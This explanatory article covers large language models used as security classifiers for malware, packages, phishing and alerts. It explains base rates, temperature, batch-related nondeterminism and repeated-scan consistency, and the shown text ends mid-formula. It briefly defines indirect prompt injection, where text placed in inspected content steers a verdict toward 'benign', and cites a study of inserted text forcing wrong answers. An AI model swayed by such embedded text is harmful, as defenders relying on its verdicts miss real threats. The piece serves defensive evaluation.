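# Large language models as security classifiers: inconsistent verdicts, injected instructions and outdated knowledge

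## What is an LLM-based security classifier, and how does it reach a verdict?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. An LLM-based security classifier is a system that uses an LLM's output to decide, or help decide, whether an item is a threat. The item can be a program file, a web page, a software package or an entry in a security log. The system gives the model the item and a question about it, then takes the verdict, a label such as "malicious" or "benign", from the reply.

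One main use of the technique is malware analysis, which checks whether a program is harmful. Another is malicious-package scanning, which does the same for bundles of reusable code in public registries such as PyPI, the main registry for Python, where anyone can upload. A third is phishing detection, which looks for web pages that imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. A fourth is vulnerability detection, which checks code that is usually not malicious for flaws that an attacker could exploit. NAND Research, an analyst firm, describes Google's Big Sleep as a vulnerability detection tool.

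The fifth use is alert triage in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computers. Detection rules can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, most of them about harmless activity, and a first-line analyst either closes each alert or escalates it for further investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may not be reviewed again. An attack mistakenly judged "benign" can therefore continue.

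### What the model adds to older detectors

The simplest older method is the signature. An analyst finds a short run of bytes unique to one piece of malware, and the antivirus engine blocks every file that contains those bytes. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and Jiang, 2026) notes that attackers evade signatures easily. Signatures also do little against malware that nobody has seen before.

A conventional machine-learning classifier generalises further. Engineers turn each file into a list of numbers (its size, how often each byte value occurs, which system functions it imports) and fit a model, often a set of decision trees, to many thousands of labelled examples. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold for labelling a file malicious. The decision-tree classifier that Saul and colleagues used for comparison has a threshold of 0.983, which they calibrated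 during training. The list of numbers is the weak point, because an attacker can change most of them by padding the file with dummy code, without changing what the program does.

An LLM doesn't need the list or, in the basic set-up, any labelled examples. It takes instructions in plain language and the item more or less as text. This helps with long, irregular inputs such as the reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspect file and logs what it does. Earlier neural classifiers had to drop rare entries or cut the reports short, but Saul and colleagues gave them to Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview without shortening them.

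It also lets the system judge what an item is for. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines, describes a PDF letter that demanded payment under threat of legal action. Its LLM feature, Code Insight, flagged that the supposedly German agency used a Bulgarian bank account, a contradiction that no byte pattern expresses. Security Affairs' *SVG files used in hidden malware campaign impersonating Colombian authorities* describes an image file with zero antivirus detections. The file contained a script that drew a fake court website and delivered a malicious archive, and Code Insight described the script's purpose. VirusTotal picked these cases to show its own product at work, and they don't indicate how many similar files went undetected.

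Ordinary software may need to decode an unfamiliar format before the LLM can analyze it. In the pipeline VirusTotal describes for old Flash animations (SWF files), which are compiled and compressed, this software unpacks the container, parses its structure and turns the embedded scripts back into something like source code. The LLM receives only what the software manages to extract.

The other attraction is that the reply comes with an explanation that an analyst can check, though the explanation can be badly incomplete even when the verdict is right. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, asked 13 models, including GPT-4.1, to name the specific signs of malice in 370 packages that experts had annotated line by line. The models found 41% of the signs on a weighted average, although they caught most malicious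 packages in a separate test.

### From item to verdict

*Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (Goldenits, König and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models as phishing detectors. The models were small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware.

**Collection.** The system needs the page's address and its HTML, captured after the page's scripts have run. Goldenits and colleagues left out screenshots, but other designs include them because a copied logo is good evidence of imitation.

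**Trimming.** A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the most tokens it can process at once. Among the models Ryan and colleagues compared, the window ranges from 16,000 tokens for Phi-4 to a million for GPT-4.1. Web pages can be very long, and longer prompts take more time and money, so Goldenits and colleagues ranked the parts of a page by how much they help detect phishing, with links, images and metadata highest. Their program then deleted the lowest-ranked parts until at most 5% of the page's tokens remained. Keeping up to 50% instead made the whole run take about 50% longer.

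Production systems also trim what the model reads. VirusTotal condenses each program for Apple computers, whatever its size, into an outline that fits Gemini's million-token window, and it processed 9,981 new files this way on one day in October 2025. Every such cut assumes that the evidence is in the part that is kept. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a package scanner that looks only at a package's installation script, its start-up file and any Python files the start-up file imports. The paper cites an earlier finding that 87.6% of malicious packages launch their payload on installation or import. The rest, about one in eight, may keep it in files the scanner does not read.

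The trimmed page is inserted into a prompt template. Goldenits and colleagues used one that assigns the model the role of a security expert, lists common signs of phishing and specifies a reply in JSON, a simple data format, with a risk score from 0 to 10, a true-or-false label and a short explanation. The template in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) also requires the name of the brand on the page and allows the answer "unknown". The model receives the instructions and the page as parts of the same input, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places text in the inspected content to change what the model does with that content.

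**Generation.** The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, then

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

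Suppose the next word in the reply must be "true" or "false", and at $T=1$ the probabilities are 55% and 45%. At $T=0.2$, the setting that Tsegai and colleagues used for most of their tests, the same token scores give "true" a probability of about 73%. At $T=0$ the software should always pick the most likely token, so the answer should be "true" every time. In all three cases, the word "true" alone doesn't show how close the decision was. The score from 0 to 10 is of limited help, because the model generates it as text in the same way and nobody has calibrated it as they would a conventional classifier's threshold.

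The order of the fields also matters. In the template of Goldenits and colleagues, the explanation comes last, after the label, so it cannot have contributed to the label unless the model wrote out some reasoning before filling in the form, as the DeepSeek models in the test did.

Beyond the prompt, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, and its training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. This affects even ordinary checks. For example, *Clouding the Mirror* prompts the model to compare the page's address with the brand's legitimate domain "if known". If the company was founded after the cutoff, the model will not have that domain unless the system looks it up.

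**Parsing.** A program then has to find the label in the reply, which can fail. Goldenits and colleagues ran each model five times on 80 inputs (40 pages, each trimmed to two lengths). Three of the 15 models returned valid JSON every time. The largest Qwen3 model in the test and the smallest Llama model failed in all five runs on 77 of the 80 inputs. Some models wrote extra text before the JSON and reached the 1,000-token reply limit before finishing the answer. Larger commercial models format their replies more reliably, but they can decline to answer. In the test by Saul and colleagues, Gemini returned a prohibited-content error on three of the 1,000 sandbox reports, all three of which described malware. The designer has to choose in advance whether an item without a valid verdict goes through (the system fails open) or stays on hold (it fails closed).

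**Action.** The system then acts on the verdict by blocking the page, quarantining the file, closing the alert or sending the item to a person. Few designs run the LLM on every item, because it is slow. CHASE, which runs on locally hosted Qwen3 models, takes a median of four and a half minutes per package. Toda and Mori therefore propose using fast conventional scanners to clear most harmless packages first, running the LLM only on the rest, and leaving the final decision to people. Packages on which the analysis repeatedly times out would go to manual review.

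### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Two numbers describe how well a classifier separates threats from harmless items. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real threats that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. How far an analyst can trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of threats among all the items inspected.

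Saul and colleagues measured a recall close to 96% and a false positive rate close to 9% for Gemini on sandbox reports. If a classifier with rates of 96% and 9% scanned 1,000,000 files, of which 0.1% were malicious, it would catch 960 of the 1,000 malicious files and wrongly flag 89,910 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Analysts would receive 90,870 alarms, of which about 1% would be correct.

In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

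$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

On a test set that is half malware, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 91%. Researchers often use such balanced sets. Goldenits and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an LLM judges each page separately and learns nothing from the proportion of malicious pages in the set. This is a fair argument for recall and the false positive rate, but not for precision, which changes with that proportion even if the model performs equally well on each class.

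Microsoft's figures for Project Ire, a prototype LLM malware classifier, show how much precision depends on the share of files that are malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.83 and a false positive rate of 2% on a set of Windows drivers. These figures are consistent only if roughly half the drivers were malicious. If 0.1% were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would make about 4% of alarms correct. Recall also varies between sets of files. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reports that the prototype found only about a quarter of the malware among nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify.

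Real base rates vary widely. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, about one in eight of the example classifier's alarms would be correct. They tested detection on a sample of 103 files, with about nine harmless files for every malicious one. Even at this lower ratio, fewer than half the alarms were correct in 51% of the combinations of model, prompt style and temperature they tried.

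The false positive rate therefore has to fall to about the base rate before even half the alarms are genuine. Toda and Mori report a false positive rate of 0.08% and a recall of 98.4% for CHASE. With those rates, about 94% of alarms would be correct at PyPI's ratio, and about 55% at the example's base rate of 0.1%. But the false positive rate is based on two false alarms among 2,475 harmless packages, and a third would have lowered the 55% to below half.

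An LLM can also be used to close the false alarms that other detectors raise. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an LLM used this way cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown evidence of a real attack. Tsegai and colleagues found much the same when they gave 1,247 alerts and a set of search tools to the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. They tried five ways of organising the investigation, and the best still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Much of the trouble seems to have come from treating an empty search result as proof that an alert was harmless. In four of the five set-ups, the system dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when no search returned any records. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web-server probing in a single simulated campaign, so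 the exact percentages may not apply to other networks.

Newer models have done better on tests that seem easier. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 genuine alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones in one set. GPT-5 got 34 of 35 cases right in another set, where its only error was to miss one of the five genuine attacks. It is hard to put much weight on recall measured on so few attacks.

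The arithmetic above treats recall and the false positive rate as fixed properties of a classifier, but they are less fixed for an LLM. The same model can return different verdicts on the same item with the same prompt. An attacker who controls the item can insert text that pushes the verdict towards "benign". A threat that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff may resemble nothing in its training data.

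## Why can the same file get two different verdicts?

A classifier may label a file "malicious" the first time an analyst submits it and "benign" the second. If the model, prompt and file were identical both times, this is nondeterminism. Either the software picked different tokens at random, or the arithmetic behind the token scores came out slightly differently. The set-up may also have changed between submissions, because someone reworded the prompt or the provider changed the model or its servers without announcing it. The cause matters because lowering the temperature only reduces the randomness in picking tokens.

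### Random sampling

When the label can only be "malicious" or "benign", the temperature formula from the previous section becomes simpler. Let $d$ be the score of "malicious" minus the score of "benign". Then

$$P(\text{malicious})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

If "malicious" scores $d=0.4$ higher than the other label, its probability $P$ is 0.60 at temperature $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=0.2$. Two runs disagree with probability $2P(1-P)$, which is 48% at $T=1$ and 21% at $T=0.2$. If the gap $d$ is 4, two runs at $T=1$ disagree only about 3.5% of the time. Sampling therefore causes inconsistent verdicts mainly for files on which the two labels score about equally.

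The formula covers only the token that carries the label. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the software samples every token of that reasoning too, and $d$ depends on the resulting text. Two runs on the same file can therefore produce quite different values of $d$.

Developers can leave sampling on without noticing. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses an LLM to grade items as "pass" or "fail". The tool's code set neither a temperature nor a seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random picks), so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. For items near the decision boundary, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 identical runs. The grader resembles a malware scanner in that it reads an item and returns one of two labels.

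Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts much more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models as graders and measured how often their verdicts changed between repeated trials. This flip rate fell from 13.3% at a temperature of 1 to 2.8% at zero for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refuses harmful requests, and found a similar drop in the flip rate, from 23.6% at a temperature of 1 to 5.1% at zero.

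### Rounding at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero nothing random remains in the pick, but the scores themselves can still change. Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a research post from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

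$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0$$

$$0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

In the first line, rounding removes 0.1 because it is too small relative to $10^{20}$. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. LLMs usually run at much lower precision than this example. The common bfloat16 format holds only two or three significant decimal digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1.0 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). Computing each token score involves a great many such additions.

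The order of the additions depends mostly on how busy the server is. To use its graphics processors (GPUs) efficiently, a server groups simultaneous requests into a batch. The GPU software then chooses the fastest way to divide up the work for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, $a$ to $d$. If the batch holds one request, the software splits the sum between two processing units so that part of the GPU doesn't sit idle, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch holds four requests, each unit handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. The rounding can differ between the two orders, so the score for a file can depend on how many other requests the server was handling, although nothing from those requests enters the calculation.

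Thinking Machines Lab argues that differing verdicts are rarely caused by the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many processing units finish, though this is a common explanation. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The server would also give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control the other requests.

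There are exceptions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reran a model on Nvidia's GH200 chips and got exactly matching values at only 30% of positions. The differences came from one library for computing attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Disabling that library made the reruns match everywhere. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests that variation in hosted models may also come from mixture-of-experts routing, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

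### Why only near-ties flip

At temperature zero, rounding changes the label only if it changes the sign of $d$. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two runs of a model chose different words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. These probabilities imply a score gap of about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. For scores between 16 and 32, 0.125 is one rounding step in bfloat16. A shift of that size would leave a file with $d=0.4$ labelled "malicious", but it could change the label of a file with $d=0.1$.

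Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step changed over 50 runs on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5 points. The large changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

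The underlying scores moved by similar amounts for all tokens, so the difference comes from the formula. At $T=1$, a small change in $d$ changes $P$ by $P(1-P)$ times that amount, or a quarter of it when $P=0.5$ and about a hundredth when $P=0.99$. The variation grew with batch size but was nearly the same across the four models and four types of chip.

This suggests that a classifier should be fairly stable at temperature zero if it returns only a label. If it reasons at length, it may generate thousands of tokens, and rounding can change the output at any token where the top candidates are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York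 City".

After a flip like this, the texts quickly diverge, because the model uses its own earlier output to choose each new token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. In the 80 requests they plotted, hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference. After that, most pairs of outputs shared almost no further stretch of text. In a malware report, the first difference might be whether the model calls a script "an installer" or "a downloader", and the rest of the analysis would build on that word.

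Different reasoning can still lead to the same label. Both groups of Feynman answers were right, for example, because Queens is in New York City. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on final answers by running models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. These tests also changed the hardware, so they don't isolate the effect of a busy server. Average accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, if some become right while others become wrong.

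### What batch-invariant inference fixes, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant inference, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. With the new code, 1,000 runs of the same prompt about Richard Feynman gave identical answers.

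Batch-invariant software is slower because it uses one fixed method, which can't be the fastest for every batch size. On a single GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention routine reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version built into SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. That version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable at temperatures above zero, but at the time it didn't support mixture-of-experts models. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for repeatable output in a batch of 11 cut the server's throughput from 931 to about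 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower code. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Both groups were promoting an alternative, so they had an interest in showing where the existing method does badly.

LLM-42 and CoRun make output repeatable without changing most of the fast code. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates text in the usual way, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and goes back wherever a token doesn't match. Only requests that need repeatable output require the extra work, which would suit a provider that serves security verdicts alongside ordinary chat. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size while the model generates its response. Zhao and colleagues report that CoRun achieves 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant code.

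The slowdown may be shrinking further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, claims batch-invariant operation with minimal overhead, and *Detent* (2026) advertises "near-stock speed" for two widely used serving programs.

However, CoRun guarantees the same output only on the same type of hardware, with the same software versions, number format and division of the model between GPUs. Higher precision reduces the variation caused by changes in this setup. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the 500-problem set fell from about 1 percentage point to 0.12. Storing the model in 32 bits doubles the memory it needs, but their software avoids most of that increase by storing the model in 16 bits and doing only the calculations in 32.

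### What a customer can control

An organisation that runs its own model can switch on these modes, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer them. The hosted services in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination in automated decisions, offered no control over temperature or seed. The one locally run model did, but it still made different decisions on identical requests at temperature zero.

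In Tamba's study, ordinary settings made verdicts more consistent but didn't stop them from changing. The study used 690 API calls (requests sent to a model by a program) across two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the number of changed verdicts. Even with forced greedy decoding, which allows the software to consider only the single highest-scoring token, the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items changed between runs. Greedy decoding removes the random pick, but a different token can still score highest on another run. Because the test concentrated on borderline items, it doesn't show how many ordinary items would get inconsistent verdicts.

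Tamba adds that Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so users of those models can't apply the main remedy for inconsistent verdicts.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the changes that remained at temperature zero to rounding and batching on the provider's side. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because customers see only the reply, not the batch size or the arithmetic behind it.

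### Different wording

Unlike noise, rewording the prompt can move the score gap itself. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a model grading another model's output gave generous marks when simply asked to assess quality, and judged differently when told to be strict. Asking whether a file "could be harmful" may likewise produce more alarms than asking for proof of malice. The two wordings could then give opposite verdicts on the same file, even if each gives the same verdict on every run.

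Repeating the run won't expose a wrong answer caused by added text. *JevOut* (2026) added passages of natural text to questions for a decision model called Jev and collected cases where the addition changed the answer to a targeted wrong one. When it retested 100 of these cases ten times each, Jev gave the same wrong answer at least eight times in 97 cases, and all ten times in 93.

The text that reaches the model can also change when nobody has edited the prompt template. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) compares a plain API call with the same prompt inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model use tools over several steps. The harness adds its own instructions. Smaller changes may also alter a verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2–9% of their verdicts when judgements were repeated at temperature zero or with a random string inserted in the prompt. Scan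 numbers and timestamps in a security prompt might have the same effect as the random strings, though the tests did not involve security classifiers.

### Changes on the provider's side

A provider can alter a model's results without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted token generation on some servers. The third was a compiler error in the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens, a step greedy decoding also uses.

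A classifier built on Claude could have given different verdicts on the same file in those weeks, depending on which server received the request. It is unknown whether this happened, because none of these accounts measured security verdicts. Pinning the model version wouldn't have prevented it, because the faults were in the servers. Customers also couldn't count on a quick warning. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

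To detect such a change, an operator first needs to know how much the verdicts vary without it. *Thumb on the scale* measured this variation, which it calls the noise floor, on 378 submissions by counting the outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled on the same items again. A new model or harness has a demonstrable effect only if it changes clearly more outcomes than that. The repeats came six weeks after the original runs, so the measured noise floor may include the effects of changes that the providers made in the meantime. Repeats on the same day would better separate those effects from the judge's own variation.

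### A repeatable verdict can be wrong

None of the remedies for nondeterminism makes a verdict more likely to be right. If the file with $d=0.4$ is harmless, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the chance of a false alarm from 60% to 88%. With batch-invariant inference at temperature zero, the model raises a false alarm every time.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured consistency and correctness separately. They asked open models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, repeating each question ten times, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% of the questions, but it was consistently wrong on 29%.

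A model's overall accuracy can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3-8B scored 52% on average, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point over the ten runs, yet it was consistent on just 25% of the questions. A classifier whose detection rate barely changes between test runs may therefore still give the same file different verdicts.

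Agreement between runs does carry some information when sampling is on. At $T=1$, a file with $d=0.4$ would get ten "malicious" verdicts in a row less than 1% of the time, so ten in a row suggest a much wider gap. At $T=0$, the same file would normally get all ten, however narrow the gap. Results from Pinhanez and colleagues fit this. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, 73% of the consistent answers were right at $T=0.3$, and 86% at $T=1$, where fewer answers were consistent. But a wide gap can favor the wrong answer. Even at $T=1$, Mixtral was consistently wrong on 29% of the questions.

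## How often do verdicts change between identical runs?

How often verdicts change depends heavily on the task. When a model at temperature zero gives each item a single label, about one label in twenty may change over three runs. When it searches a whole program and lists the flaws it finds, two scans can produce quite different lists. Researchers have mostly measured this on vulnerability detection, so the rates may not apply to malware or phishing.

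*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, all now long out of date, on 228 pieces of code, some with a flaw and some with the flaw patched. Every model, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, changed its answer between runs on at least one test.

### One label per item

The most direct measurement of a classifier comes from a study of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025. They picked out suspicious ones with pattern matching and a set of ready-made filters, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each of these as vulnerable or benign at temperature zero. Over three identical runs on 200 skills, the label changed for 11 of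 them, or 5.5%. Over three differently worded prompts, it changed for 18, or 9.0%. (Liu and colleagues give these counts in an appendix. Their main text describes the repeats as covering the full set of suspicious skills, which numbered 12,847.)

The chance that a second scan of a randomly chosen skill contradicts the first is about 3.7%, lower than the 5.5% of skills that were unstable across three runs. With two possible labels, three runs that disagree can only split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree on each unstable skill. A test with more runs would probably have found more unstable skills, which makes it hard to compare studies that used three, five and ten runs.

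The 9.0% also includes changes caused by nondeterminism, because each of the three prompts was a separate run. Nondeterminism by itself would change about 5.5% of the labels, so the wording may account for only the remaining 3.5 points, or seven skills.

Seven skills changed label under both tests. If the changes in each test had been random, only about one skill would have changed in both ($11\times18/200$). The instability therefore seems concentrated in a small set of borderline skills, as expected if only near-ties flip. Altogether, 22 skills, or 11%, changed label at least once. Liu and colleagues estimate that even if all such labels flipped, their overall estimate that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable would change by only about 1.4 percentage points. The instability matters much more to someone deciding whether to install a particular skill.

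Verdicts are less stable when the model has more labels to choose from. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) had models classify the weakness in pieces of Python code using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue with over 900 entries. Each model ran three times on two datasets. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave the same answer all three times on 82% of one dataset, while the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did so on only 8% of the other. Counting two matching answers out of three as agreement raised the agreement rate by an average of 24 points on the first dataset and 36 on the second.

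The models ranked in nearly the same order on both datasets (rank correlation 0.96), so consistency seems to depend a good deal on the model. Every model was less consistent on the second dataset, so consistency also depends on the code. These figures probably overstate how often a plain "vulnerable" verdict would change, since a model can find a flaw in all three runs and classify it differently each time.

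Some studies report only how much a model's average score varies between runs. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract facts, such as the group responsible and the vulnerabilities it used, from 350 reports on past attacks. They repeated each prompt ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, then computed a range for the average precision and recall. The range was at most 0.02 wide when the answer was in the report. When the model had to supply facts about a group from its training, the range reached 0.06, for Gemini's recall on vulnerabilities (0.19 to 0.25).

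A range of 0.02 does not show how often individual answers change between runs. It also describes an average over several runs, which varies less than a single run does.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports a "verdict consistency" of about 81% for four Claude models, but this figure mostly reflects changes in the code under inspection. In each run, a model wrote new Python programs from the same 26 prompts, an LLM reviewer looked for flaws, and the first model rewrote the code to fix them. Two conventional scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, then counted the remaining flaws, and this count alone determined whether the verdict was "pass", "partial" or "fail". The reviewer could affect the verdict only through the fixes it prompted. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an LLM's verdict on the same program changes between runs.

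The measure also gives fairly high scores to inconsistent verdicts. For each prompt, Surikov calculated the share of the ten runs that gave the most common verdict, then averaged these shares over all prompts. Choosing between two verdicts by coin toss would score about 62%. On average, only about 8 of the 26 prompts led to the same verdict in all ten runs.

### Searching a whole program

A model's verdicts can vary more when it has to find the flaw itself. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. The models worked as agents, choosing which files to open and which commands to run, with each tool's default settings. Neef and colleagues used five prompts per plugin and ran each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt three times per model, which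 produced 360 reports.

A combination counted as consistent if the model found the known flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was consistent on 19 of the 20 combinations, GPT-5.4 on 17, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on 15 each, and the two Qwen models on 10 each.

In these scores, a model counts as consistent even if it misses the flaw in every run. No model ever found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, so each got five consistent results there. On the other three plugins, Gemini was consistent on 14 of 15 combinations, Claude on 10 and each Qwen model on 5. Gemini was more consistent than Claude but detected the known flaw less often, in 48% of its reports compared with 63% of Claude's.

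Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in exactly 7 of the 20 combinations in each of the three runs, but this steady 35% detection rate hid inconsistent results on ten combinations. At most three combinations can therefore have succeeded in all three runs, so at least four of the seven successes in each run were on combinations where the model failed in another run.

Neef and colleagues looked only for flaws they already knew about. In practice, a developer gets a list of reported flaws without knowing which are real. The security company Snyk (2026) tested how many of these reports reappear when the same scan is repeated. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at two effort settings each, and Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Each of these five configurations scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times, for a total of 250 scans.

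Snyk used the 44 findings from its conventional scanner, Snyk Code, as a reference list. Snyk Code returns the same findings every time it runs on the same code. When a Claude configuration reported something on the list, it usually did so consistently, and 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs. Findings that were not on the list varied far more between runs, with 80 of 161 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five.

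Part of that gap may come from the way Snyk counted. A report matched the reference list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file or on the wrong line. But Snyk treated two unmatched reports as the same only if their type, file and line all agreed, so if a model described the same problem twice but pointed to different lines, Snyk would have counted two reports that each appeared once. Snyk acknowledges that other ways of counting would change the percentages.

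Consistency also varied widely between configurations. Opus 4.6 at medium effort repeated all 25 of its matched findings in every run and produced five unmatched reports, all of which appeared in at least two runs. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 unmatched reports, 37 of which appeared only once. The newer and more expensive Opus 4.7 was more like Sonnet, with 17 of its 36 unmatched reports appearing only once.

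The list can't establish which reports are true, because it is the output of Snyk Code, a product that Snyk sells. The product's score of 100% means only that it reproduced its own findings. Snyk acknowledges this and describes a case in which Claude was probably right. One application inserted a user-supplied value directly into a database command, the classic form of SQL injection. All 25 model scans reported the flaw, but Snyk Code didn't.

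In another application, all 25 scans also reported SQL injection, this time wrongly. The code assembled what looked like a database command, but the function that received it only printed the text and returned an empty list. A reviewer who trusted a report because repeated scans produced it would have accepted this one too.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) provides the longest series of identical scans. Its scanner is built on the patch history of known vulnerabilities and uses an LLM agent to judge whether suspicious places in the code are faulty. Ten scans with GPT-5-mini of the same version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, returned between 125 and 147 findings each.

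The runs returned similar numbers of findings, but the findings themselves differed. On average, three runs recovered 75.8% of the findings that appeared in any of the ten, and five runs recovered 85.7%. A second run added 32 findings to the first, and a third added 18 more. That works out to very roughly 245 different findings across the ten runs, of which a single run returned a little over half.

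Many of the extra findings may be false alarms, so a longer list doesn't prove better detection. But combining the ten runs clearly helped on one group of five vulnerabilities, where a typical run reported one and all ten together reported four.

### Why a second scan adds less than expected

The simplest calculation of what repetition achieves assumes that each threat has the same chance $p$ of detection on every run. The chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is then

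$$(1-p)^n$$

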